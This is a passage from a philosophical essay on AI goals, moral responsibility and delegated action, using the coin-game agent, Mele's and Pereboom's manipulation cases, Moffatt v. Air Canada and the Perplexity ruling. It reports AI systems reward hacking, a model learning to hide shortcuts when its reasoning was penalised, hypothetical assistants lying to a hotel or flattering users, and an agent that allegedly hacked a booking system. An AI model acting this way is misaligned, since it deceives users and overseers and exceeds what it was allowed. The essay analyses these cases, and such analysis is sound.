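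In another of their experiments, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and it needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, so it always made sense to collect them. In a new version with more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Popa claims in step 3 that the goals a system sets for itself serve the goals its designers gave it. Collecting keys began as a means to opening chests, but the agent kept doing it when it no longer served that end. People sometimes do this too, as when someone who began saving money in order to spend it becomes a miser.

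Those agents were small networks in simple games, but language models also learn things their developers don't want. In the small training run Google described, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too, and signs of shortcuts in its solutions became more frequent.

Google was trying to discourage shortcuts, so we have to explain the increase by what the model learned, not by what Google wanted. This is evidence against step 2 if "come from" means that designers specify a system's goals and the system then pursues them. Popa could still say that designers *try* to set the goals, but we would learn less from that about what the system is pursuing.

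We can't tell from the increase exactly what the model was aiming at. A model that cheats might be trying to pass a test, finish quickly or please the user. It might also be repeating a habit that earned rewards in training. An experimenter could tell the model that nobody will check its work and that only a genuine solution will be useful. If it then stopped cheating, it had probably been cheating to pass the check. If it carried on when cheating achieved nothing, a habit would be more likely. Similarly, the agent in the coin game may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or may just have had a habit of moving right. Putting the end on the left would help to distinguish the two.

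### Whose goal is an unintended one?

A defender of Popa could reply that these systems are malfunctioning. In one of her cases, the mental-health program decides too early that a patient has recovered, and the patient relapses. Popa treats this as a failure at the task of monitoring, which calls for better programming or training. The coin-game agent and a model that cheats also fail at their tasks. We recognise these failures only by comparing what the systems do with what people wanted. Rehak goes further and attributes unexpected behaviour in digital systems to randomness or error. He also thinks the systems are more like tools than agents, because companies correct them when they don't fulfil their purposes.

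Calling these failures malfunctions is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us how the system is working. A thermostat with a broken sensor malfunctions without pursuing anything new. An accountant who steals also malfunctions, from her employer's point of view, but she is carrying out a plan, and we won't catch her by treating her thefts as random errors. The coin-game agent is more like the accountant in this respect, because it still uses its abilities to get somewhere. A company's ability to retrain a system doesn't show that the system had no goals before, just as a doctor's curing a patient of a craving doesn't show that the patient never had it.

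If an unintended aim is a goal at all, it seems to be the system's own. Langosco and colleagues didn't want their agent to run past the coin. The developers of a cheating model don't want it to cheat, and neither does a user who needs working software. The developers might have caused the cheating by rewarding the wrong thing, but causing someone to have a goal isn't the same as having it. A father who wants his son to play the piano, and forces him to practise, may make him determined never to play again, but that determination is the son's.

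It would then be strange if a system owned only the goals that its makers didn't intend. Suppose two agents go through similar training in the coin game. One learns to reach the coin and the other learns to reach the end of the level. If reaching the end is the second agent's own goal, reaching the coin should be the first agent's own goal, even though its designers also wanted that. Two people can want the same thing, and a child's aim to be honest is still her own if her parents hoped she would have it.

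This shows only that a system can have its own goals in the way a rat or a collie does, not that it endorses those goals or could give them up for good reasons. If what looks like a goal turns out to be a habit, the question of whose goal it is doesn't arise.

Suppose Ana's AI assistant tells her, without checking, that a ticket is refundable. Ana wanted an accurate answer, and so did the company that trained the assistant. Telling the company that its product has malfunctioned gives it a reason to fix the problem. But to predict when the problem will happen again, the company needs to know whether the assistant was aiming to inform Ana and failed, or was aiming to give her an answer she would like.

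## Does being designed rule out being responsible?

If Ana's assistant has learned that users like to hear that a ticket is refundable, and tells her so for that reason, she may lose her money and want to blame somebody. An agent is *morally responsible* for an action if it can fairly be praised or blamed for it. Most philosophers think that no present machine is morally responsible. But suppose a future assistant understood why it is wrong to mislead people and could change its behaviour for that reason. Some philosophers think it still couldn't be responsible, because people designed it to be the way it is.

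### The robot and the brainwashed philosopher

People who deny that machines can be responsible usually claim that machines lack some ability, such as feeling emotions. Engineers can reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this reply by granting that engineers might one day build a robot with every ability that responsibility requires, including consciousness and critical reflection on its values. They argue that the robot still might not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how the robot got these abilities.

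They use an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an academic who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many other things more than work. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new values when she reflects on them. The two women are now alike in the relevant psychological respects, but Mele thinks only Ann governs herself, because of how Beth acquired her values.

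A new robot has no earlier values for anyone to erase. However, Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. He calls these values *compelled* if the agent can't shed them and didn't arrange this herself. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position:

1. A robot needs some objective, such as a reward function, or it would do nothing at all.
2. Its designers supply this objective, and the robot can't shed it.
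3. So the objective is compelled.
4. An agent isn't responsible for actions that stem from compelled values.
5. So the robot isn't responsible for what it does.

On this view, it makes no difference if the robot learns to do things its designers didn't expect, because the objective guides what it learns. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a mercenary who got his values from a tyrannical father, comes to doubt them, and becomes a peace activist. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they apply the argument to every possible robot, since all robots are engineered.

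Step 2 is open to doubt. They grant that a robot can reflect critically on its values, but such a robot could presumably give up many of them. Their argument requires at least one objective that the robot can't give up, and they suggest the reward function. But a reward function may be used only in training, and a system can learn to pursue something else, as the game-playing agent that ran past the coin did.

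People also have desires they can't shed, such as the desire to avoid pain. Hakli and Mäkelä add that a compelled value needn't come from another agent, so evolution could compel our values just as an engineer compels a robot's. If people are responsible and robots aren't, some other difference between them must explain why.

### Ernie and Professor Plum

Philosophers have looked for such a difference in the debate about free will. *Determinism* is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. *Compatibilists* think people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, and *incompatibilists* deny this. Some arguments for incompatibilism start from a person whom someone else has manipulated or designed.

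The best known is Mele's zygote argument, which Kearns (2011) examines in *Aborting the zygote argument*. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time, so she assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) atom by atom and places it in a woman called Mary. She has worked out that it will grow into Ernie, a sane and self-controlled man who will decide, after thinking it over rationally, to do exactly what brings the event about. In a later version, she plans everything Ernie ever does. The argument runs:

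1. Because of the way his zygote came about, Ernie isn't free or responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came about and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele himself is undecided about compatibilism, but he thinks a compatibilist should reject the first premise, because he sees no way around the second.

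Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion through a series of four cases, in *Living without Free Will* (2001). In each, Professor Plum kills a Ms White for selfish reasons, after deliberating and without any irresistible urge:

- Neuroscientists control his reasoning directly, from moment to moment.
- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
- His family and community trained him strictly as a child to reason in this way.
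- Nobody manipulated him, but he lives in a deterministic world.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists control him directly. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible. For example, it can't matter whether the programming happened a few seconds before the murder or forty years before. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary deterministic case either.

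A compatibilist can argue through the cases in reverse order. If Plum is responsible when he has grown up normally, and nothing relevant changes from one case to the next, then he is also responsible when neuroscientists have programmed him from birth. A machine with Plum's abilities might then be responsible too.

Hakli and Mäkelä can't accept either conclusion. They have to say that Ernie isn't responsible and ordinary people are, so they need a reason to reject Mele's second premise. Kearns offers one by asking why Ernie isn't free. If it is because the past determined his actions, the argument is circular. If it is because Diana manipulated him, he differs from ordinary people, whom nobody has manipulated.

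Schlosser says in *Manipulation and the zygote argument* that Diana can't get what she wants just by building the right zygote. She also has to place it where everything Ernie meets over thirty years will fit his character as she planned. In ordinary life, as far as we know, nobody has arranged such a fit. It may not matter if another agent arranges only the situation in which an adult acts. A man who breaks a promise when Diana tempts him still seems responsible, because the temptation only brings out the character he already had. It matters more if she also arranges the circumstances that formed his character.

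Like Diana, AI developers choose much of what shapes a system's character, but unlike her, they can't foresee most of the situations it will meet or exactly what it will do in them.

### Does the past matter?

According to *non-historical* theories of responsibility, only an agent's make-up at the time of action matters. Harry Frankfurt, for example, holds that responsibility depends on whether the agent identifies with the desires that move her, however she came to have them. *Historical* theories also require her to have the right kind of past, or at least not the wrong kind.

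In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories, though some theories make this much harder than others. His doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), sets out the main replies to cases like Ernie's.

Frankfurt and Gary Watson hold that Ernie is responsible if he now has the right psychological make-up. On their view, a designer who wants to build a responsible agent has to give it the right abilities, but its origins don't matter. Their view also implies that Beth is responsible for what she does after the brainwashing, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

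John Martin Fischer thinks that an agent's history matters, but he treats Beth and Ernie differently. The brainwashers overrode values that Beth already had, whereas Diana had nothing to override, so Ernie's way of making decisions is his own. On this view, a designer may give an agent its first values without making it any less responsible, but changing them later would be more likely to reduce its responsibility. A company that retrained an assistant that had already formed its own values would be treating it much as the dean treated Beth.

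Other philosophers think Ernie isn't responsible, or is less responsible than an ordinary person. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares him with Bernie, his exact double, whose zygote came about in the usual way. Since nobody overrode Ernie's values, a theory like Fischer's can't explain why the two should differ in responsibility. The alternative is to focus on Diana. According to *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2*, Marcela Herdova proposes that Ernie is Diana's tool. The signs of this include that Diana secretly ensures he acts in certain ways and has an interest in his doing so.

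Robyn Repko Waller thinks that a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if another agent intended him to do it and successfully intervened to bring it about. On this view, a designer could build a responsible agent by not planning its particular acts. But Fischer doubts that Ernie would be any more responsible if Diana had assembled the same zygote by accident, and Gudmunsen agrees that her intentions don't matter.

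Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look instead for the *causal source* of an action, the factor that it depends on most reliably across different circumstances. When you go home, you are normally the source of that action, because you would go if you decided to and wouldn't if you decided not to. Diana is the source of what Ernie does, because she would have built a different zygote if she had wanted him to act differently.

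Gudmunsen's thesis adds that a causal source removes responsibility only if it is another agent's action. A pothole may be the main cause of a crash without excusing a driver who wasn't paying attention. On this theory, a designer can build a responsible agent only if her own choices aren't the source of most of what it does.

### Three machines that lie

Suppose three assistants each falsely tell a hotel that Ana has a cheaper offer elsewhere. Each has all the present abilities that responsibility requires, and they differ only in their history.

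The first assistant's developer planned this lie to this hotel on this day and built the assistant to tell it. The second assistant's developer gave it general values, including honesty and getting good prices, and let it learn from thousands of negotiations. It learned to lie when a discount was large enough. The third assistant's developer let simple programs copy themselves with random changes in a simulated world. She didn't choose which ones survived, and she had no idea that any of them would negotiate, let alone lie.

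| What the theory requires of the past | Planned lie | Lie learned from general values | Lie nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Can be responsible | Can be responsible | Can be responsible |
| Nobody overrode the agent's earlier values | Can be responsible | Can be responsible, unless later training overrode its values | Can be responsible |
| No other agent intended the act and brought it about | Less responsible, or not at all | Can be responsible | Can be responsible |
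| No other agent's action is the causal source of the act | Not responsible | Disputed | Can be responsible |
| The act doesn't stem from a compelled value | Not responsible if it can't shed the objective | Not responsible if it can't shed the objective | Not responsible if it can't shed the objective |

The assistant that learned from general values is the closest to present AI systems. Gudmunsen claims in his thesis that designers are the causal source of most of what such systems do, so the systems fail his test. But on Deery and Nahmias's account, it isn't obvious that the designers are the causal source. The developer's choices were the same on the days when the assistant lied as on the days when it told the truth. The differences were the size of the discount and how the assistant weighed it against honesty.

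Gudmunsen could reply that the developer's choices explain why the assistant is the kind that lies for a large discount. Parents also influence what kind of people their children become, but he thinks they are rarely the source of what their children do, because chance and evolution determine most of a child's make-up. Similarly, the developer chooses the rewards used in training but not most of what the network learns from them.

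Gudmunsen thinks that if a developer listed possible desires and let a computer pick some at random, her choice of what to list would still give her too much influence. He sees more hope in artificial evolution. Oddly, this implies that an assistant whose developer took care to make it honest would deserve less credit for telling the truth than one that became honest without anyone intending it.

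### What most people think of Diana's creation

Both sides of this debate rely on intuitions about the cases. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova tested whether ordinary people share the intuition that Ernie isn't responsible. In his first study, each of 532 people read one of six stories about a man called Bill. In one, a goddess creates Bill's zygote, knowing for certain that on his thirtieth birthday he will kill his aunt to inherit her money. In another, she creates him knowing only that he probably will. In a control story, she has nothing to do with his conception. The other three stories are versions of these in which Bill uses an inheritance to set up a homeless shelter.

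Participants used a scale from −3 to 3 to rate whether it was fair to hold Bill responsible and what he deserved. When the goddess had created Bill and knew for certain what he would do, 88 per cent gave ratings that averaged above zero. The mean score for the killing was 1.90 in this story, 2.23 when she was less sure and 2.73 in the control. The first two scores didn't differ significantly, so the goddess's role seems to have reduced blame slightly whether or not the outcome was certain. Her role made no significant difference to praise for the shelter.

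A second study, with 1,111 people, used a milder act. Bill finds a wallet containing 500 dollars and either keeps it or returns it. This time 78 per cent held him responsible when the goddess had created him and was certain what he would do, and whether she had created him or only predicted his behaviour made no significant difference. Cova then gave 255 more people a story with no goddess. Bill's mean score for keeping the wallet was 1.25 in this story, compared with 0.85 when the goddess had created him.

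Cova attributes the pattern to a tendency to think that people are good deep down. When Bill does something bad, participants find it easier to believe that the act didn't come from his own deepest values. In the first study, their answers about whether it did accounted for part of the drop in blame.

A pilot study used a story that is closer to the way developers train AI systems. A scientist takes Bill from an orphanage as a baby and rewards only the behaviour that will make him grow up to kill a certain woman. Of the participants who read this story, 82 per cent still held Bill responsible, but his mean score was 1.29, compared with 2.61 in the control version.

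These results don't show that designed agents are responsible, and nobody asked the participants about machines. Mele doubts that untrained people's judgements about such complicated cases tell us much. But Hakli and Mäkelä offer their argument as support for a common intuition that robots aren't moral agents, and most of Cova's participants didn't think having a designer was enough to excuse Bill.

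### An agent that cannot reject its reward

Sripada (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, gives a different reason to doubt that machines can be responsible. Suppose a reinforcement learning agent's reward function gives it 10 points for cheese and nothing for grapes. It might get grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if it knows what each action leads to and makes no mistakes, it will always choose the cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because it learns by finding out what brings more reward.

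Now suppose the reward is for harming people rather than for cheese. The agent can't knowingly and competently choose to help anyone instead, and it can't acquire a better reward function by learning. Sripada concludes that it isn't truly responsible for the harm.

He considers several possible solutions. Giving the agent a more complicated world to act in doesn't change its goals, and adding randomness only makes it less predictable. A higher-level reward function could select the lower-level one, but then the higher-level one would itself be fixed. The designer could reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires, and it could then revise its moral principles by reasoning about them. But an agent rewarded for serving its selfish interests could follow the same reasoning and be unmoved by it.

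The last attempt to avoid this conclusion compares rewards with beliefs. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will normally come to agree if they see enough tosses. Perhaps agents with different rewards would also converge on the right aims, given enough experience. Sripada replies that a reward function is like the standard of accuracy we use to judge opinions, rather than a starting opinion, and that seeing more tosses doesn't change this standard.

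This argument doesn't depend on design, because in Sripada's view biology could fix a reward function just as a designer could. He also thinks it plausible that people are reinforcement learning agents too. If they are, the argument implies that they aren't truly responsible either. So even if it succeeds, it gives no reason to excuse a machine while blaming a person who works in the same way.

It is also unclear how well the argument applies to language models. The software that calculates the reward is normally no longer running when people use the model, and the model then acts on whatever aims training left it with. Suppose a developer rewarded a model for pleasing users, but it learned to be honest even when users disliked the truth. Its honesty would be a mistake by the standard of the reward, but not necessarily by the standard of what the model is now trying to do.

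### Responsible in which sense?

Even if an agent can't help being selfish, we may still think badly of it. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) distinguish two kinds of responsibility. In the *basic desert* sense, a responsible wrongdoer deserves to suffer some harm, such as harsh blame. Responsibility in the *attributability* sense means only that it is fitting to judge the wrongdoer as, say, ruthless, and to disapprove of what it did.

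Altehenger and colleagues imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose only goal on the road is profit. One night it detects a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping or turning round would take time and nobody is watching, so it runs him over. They think Tesber is blameworthy in the attributability sense, because it did this for lack of any desire to avoid killing people. A human driver who did the same would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so, and they argue that it likewise doesn't matter that engineers made Tesber the way it is. They take no position on whether it deserves punishment.

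This answers Hakli and Mäkelä well on attributability, but it requires rather little for blame. A toddler or a dog may also lack any desire to avoid killing people. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this lack doesn't explain what a dog does, because a dog couldn't easily have had such a desire, whereas a programmer could easily have given one to Tesber. But it seems strange to blame Tesber and not the dog because somebody else could have built Tesber differently. A more natural reason to blame the human driver is that he understands what it means for a man to die and doesn't care. We would need to know whether Tesber understands this or only classifies the man as an obstacle it can drive over with little trouble.

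Altehenger and colleagues make a claim about systems that exist now or soon will. Gudmunsen claims in his article only that it is possible to design a responsible agent, and in his thesis he denies that anyone has yet done so. If he is right about the possibility, Hakli and Mäkelä's argument fails, but Ana's current assistant isn't thereby responsible for lying to a hotel. It would also have to know that what it was saying was false, understand why that matters to the people it deceives, and be able to refrain from lying for that reason.

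## When an AI system acts for someone, whose action is it?

Ana asked her AI assistant for a refundable train ticket to Lyon, but it bought a non-refundable one. The train company's records name Ana as the buyer. Most philosophers think present machines can't be blamed for what they do. If they are right, a person or a company may have to answer for the purchase. Who that is depends partly on whether Ana bought the ticket, the assistant bought it for her, or the two bought it together.

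### Tool, proxy or partner

On the *tool model*, only Ana acts. She uses the assistant as she would use a ticket machine, and the purchase is her action because she meant to get a ticket this way. Buying a non-refundable ticket is also her action, but an unintentional one, like alerting the burglar. Either she used the tool badly, perhaps by giving a vague instruction, or the tool was defective and she can complain to its maker.

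This works well for a ticket machine, because Ana chooses the train and the machine only prints the ticket. But her assistant also chose the train, which makes it seem more like a hired painter than a pen. Someone who uses a pen writes the letter herself, while someone who hires a painter *has* her house painted.

On the *proxy model*, the assistant acts and its act counts as Ana's. Kirk Ludwig analyses such cases in *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014). When a spokesperson reads out a statement, the company has made an announcement, and when a lawyer signs a settlement, her client has settled, even if he is asleep. The signature has this effect because the people involved recognise the lawyer's role. Johnson and Thomas Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (2008), compare computer systems with professionals of this kind. A tax adviser pursues her client's interests within the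 rules of her job, and in a way a tax program does too, but the adviser, unlike the program, also has interests of her own outside the job.

If a human travel agent had bought the wrong ticket, he would have exceeded the authority Ana gave him, and she could complain to him. The train company knew nothing of her instructions, so it might still hold her to the purchase. The proxy model therefore distinguishes who has to pay for the ticket from who let Ana down. It also distinguishes incompetence, such as an assistant misreading the fare rules, from disloyalty, such as an assistant choosing a fare because its maker earns a commission on it.

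The comparison is weakest when it comes to how a proxy takes on the role. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, requires the agent to consent to act for the principal. A lawyer can turn a client down, and a client can sue a lawyer who cheats him, but Ana can't sue her assistant. The law firm expects courts to ask instead whether the person or company that deployed an AI agent authorised what it did.

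On the *joint model*, Ana and the assistant act together. Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that self-driving cars and military robots have a kind of agency, but exercise it under people who set their goals and can stop or alter the machines. He regards this as collaboration with a human in charge, and holds the humans mainly responsible. Similarly, if an adult robs a bank with a child's help, they act together, but we blame the adult.

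Sebastian Köhler replies in *Instrumental Robots* (2020) that supervising a machine isn't collaborating with it. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs both intend to get it there together, but Ana's assistant probably doesn't share an intention with her in this way. Köhler thinks people use such machines as instruments that are also agents. Falconry may be a good comparison, since the falcon chooses how to attack, but the falconer is using it to catch a rabbit.

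*Acting with AI* (2026) draws on the joint model without treating AI systems as full partners. It uses Bratman's planning theory to explain why courts should consider facts such as how far a user relied on a system and whether the system departed from its task. It takes its legal basis from the rules on people who cause harm while carrying out a common plan.

A more ambitious version of the joint model would make Ana and her assistant a single group agent, like a company. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, draws on List and Philip Pettit to argue that a group agent must be able to consider its options, evaluate them and carry one out, in a way that doesn't reduce to its members' choices. The railway company whose directors voted separately on each condition met this requirement, because it reached a decision that most of them thought unjustified.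 Ana and her assistant have no such procedure. She sets the aim and can overrule the assistant, and otherwise the assistant decides. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), instead compares a company to an AI system by itself, since both are non-human agents that can affect people's lives.

| Model | Who buys the ticket? | What went wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Ana, using the assistant | She used it badly, or it was defective |
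| Proxy | The assistant, in Ana's name | It exceeded the authority she gave it |
| Joint action | Both, with Ana in charge | It did its part badly while she was supervising |
| Group agent | A group to which both belong | The group made a bad decision |

The proxy model fits this purchase best, because it allows the ticket to be Ana's even though the choice of ticket wasn't hers. But the model also needs someone Ana can sue, as a client can sue a lawyer, and the obvious candidate is the company that provides the assistant.

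### Whose attitude to risk?

A good proxy decides as the person it represents would want. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that it is often unclear whom an AI system represents, which she calls the *moral proxy problem*. Ana's assistant could represent Ana, or a designer or regulator who oversees thousands of assistants at once. According to Thoma, the right choice under uncertainty may depend on which of them it represents.

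The difference resembles one that Paul Samuelson (1963) discussed in *Risk and Uncertainty*. He offered a colleague a bet on the toss of a coin, with 200 dollars to win and 100 to lose. On average the bet gains 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 50 dollars. The colleague refused, because one toss could easily go against him, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Those would gain 5,000 dollars on average, and he would lose money overall only if he won 33 tosses or fewer:

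34 wins: 34 × 200 − 66 × 100 = +200

33 wins: 33 × 200 − 67 × 100 = −100

The chance of winning so few is about 1 in 2,300, or 0.04 per cent, as Stefánsson notes in *Is risk aversion irrational*.

Samuelson argued that these two answers are inconsistent if the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had won or lost so far. He would then refuse the hundredth bet whatever had happened in the first 99. Knowing this, he would refuse the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first. Stefánsson replies that this argument relies on the questionable principle that if you would refuse an extra bet after every possible result of the earlier ones, you must also refuse to include it in the package beforehand. A cautious person can reject this principle because she cares about how the possible results of the whole package are spread out.

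In Thoma's cases, one agent faces the single choice and another faces the hundred, so nobody is even apparently inconsistent. Suppose a rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that this is neither irrational nor wrong. But a designer who sets a rule for 100 such emergencies is choosing between saving 100 people for certain and saving 150 on average. The risky rule saves fewer people only if 33 or fewer of the rescues succeed, which is as unlikely as losing money on Samuelson's 100 bets.

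Thoma concludes that a system representing an individual may have to be cautious, whereas one representing a designer should be *risk-neutral*, choosing the option with the best average result. Russell and Norvig's rational agent, which selects the action with the highest expected score, is risk-neutral about that score. So AI systems built in the standard way already follow the rule for representing a designer, usually without anyone having discussed the choice.

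Ana's assistant could face a small version of this problem. Suppose one ticket is 20 euros cheaper than another but has a tight connection, which one traveller in ten misses and then has to spend 100 euros on a new ticket. On average the cheaper ticket saves 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10 euros, so a company that books 10,000 of them will save its customers about 100,000 euros. Ana may still prefer the safer connection.

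The total is a weaker argument here than in the rescue case. Samuelson's colleague would have collected the winnings from all 100 bets, but each traveller makes only one trip. About 1,000 of them will end up 80 euros worse off, and the other customers' savings won't compensate them. In the rescue case, the people at risk have reason to want the risky rule, because someone equally likely to be any of the four victims has a 37.5 per cent chance of rescue under that rule and a 25 per cent chance under the cautious one.

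This suggests that a machine should follow the attitude to risk of the people who bear the risk, who may be neither its user nor its designer. Ana bears the risk of missing her train connection, so her assistant can ask her. In Thoma's other example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The driver is safe either way, so it is hard to see why her caution should decide what the car does.

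Thoma also thinks her problem makes it harder for users and designers to share responsibility. It seems unfair to hold a driver responsible for a choice that makes sense only across a whole fleet of cars, or a designer for deaths that result from following drivers' wishes. But users and designers needn't be responsible for the same decision. If a company makes tight connections the default and tells its customers so, it is responsible for the default, and a customer who changes the setting is responsible for the change.

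### When nobody seems to be to blame

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. If he expected it only to watch for cancellations, it is hard to blame him for the hacking. The agent's developers may not have foreseen the hacking either.

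Andreas Matthias gave the general argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. As Popa recounts, he thought people gradually lose this control over machines that learn. Programmers can't read what such a machine has learned or check it for errors. Its surroundings come to influence its behaviour more than its initial state does. The line between training the machine and using it blurs, and nobody can supervise each operation. If the machine isn't responsible either, then nobody is responsible for what it does.

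Popa thinks the gap appears only when we leave out the human goals a machine serves. She discusses one of Matthias's examples, a Mars rover that learns to find its own way and falls into a hole. Its purpose was to explore the planet, so its engineers should have planned for falls, perhaps by adding sensors or a second machine to rescue it. She expects the engineers would accept responsibility. In another example, a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. It was meant to entertain the child, but its designers should also have made sure it was safe.

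This is sensible advice for engineers, but it mostly concerns what they should do next, whereas Matthias was asking about blame. Popa accepts that designers may not anticipate a fall the first time, and that people shouldn't be blamed for what they couldn't fully control. So the engineers may have a duty to improve the next rover without being to blame for losing this one. Popa's answer works better for the toy, since anyone who builds a fast-moving robot for children should expect collisions.

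Köhler's account offers another reply. If machines are instruments, people can be responsible for what they do through machines, even when the machines make choices of their own. The Australian successfully used his agent to get a place in the class, which makes him more than a bystander but not a hacker. Similarly, a falconer whose bird attacks a neighbour's cat has used the bird to hunt, not to kill cats. To judge his responsibility, we would ask whether he had any warning that the bird might do this and whether he should have been flying it there. The same questions apply to someone who gives an agent access to his accounts and tells it to get a result.

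In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He thinks our moral and legal practices are flexible enough to deal with technology, and he questions whether it poses a special problem for them. Holding someone responsible can mean blaming her, but it can also mean asking her to explain what happened or to put it right. The person who lost her place in the class could reasonably expect the company behind the agent to explain what happened and put it right, whether or not anyone there was at fault.

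This narrows the gap but may not close it, because there may still be nobody who deserves blame. Nobody is to blame when a healthy tree falls on a car either, but the case of an AI agent is more troubling because a company chose to sell something it couldn't fully predict and makes money from it. One remedy is to decide in advance who will pay. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. Axios describes a related dispute over whether companies should be liable for any harm their agents cause, or only when they fail to take reasonable precautions. Liability without fault would compensate the victim, though it wouldn't show that anyone had acted badly.

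### How the law assigns the act

Courts have to decide such cases without a settled theory of agency. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price flights and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

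Rivers said that Air Canada's position amounted to calling its chatbot a separate legal entity, though people often report the phrase as the airline's own. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. This is the tool model, but the airline would probably have lost on the proxy model too, since companies are normally liable for what their employees tell customers. The main question was whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, and Rivers found that it hadn't.

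California has ruled out a related defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm", as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows. The statute leaves open whether AI systems can act autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, which was the problem that worried Matthias, or that somebody else was partly at fault. In California, then, the man who wanted a place in the fitness class couldn't defend himself by saying that his agent had acted alone, but he could say that he had no reason to expect it to hack anything.

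The ruling closest to Ana's case concerns Perplexity, an AI company whose browser has an assistant that can buy things on Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site, and that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

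In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon, reasoning that the users' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They said the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, had gained access to Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

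The court applied the tool model for one narrow purpose. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might have been different if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly, or if the company had exercised more control over its agent. If Ana's assistant ran on its maker's servers instead of her laptop, the law might treat the maker as the visitor to the booking site, even though Ana wanted the same ticket and the assistant chose it in the same way. So the ruling is a poor guide to whether the assistant acts in the philosophers' sense.

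The ruling can also work against users, because if Ana is the one who visits the site, she may also be the one who breaks its rules. The judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the ruling to an earlier case about a company that recorded television programmes for its customers. The court in that case held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Ana also presses a button, but before she or the AI system has chosen a ticket.

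Ana will probably have to keep the ticket. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviews what it does. Other countries have similar rules. The company running the booking site also has no way of knowing what Ana told her assistant. She has a better complaint against the assistant's maker, though it would probably depend, as Moffatt's did, on whether the maker had taken reasonable care.

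### What delegating does to people

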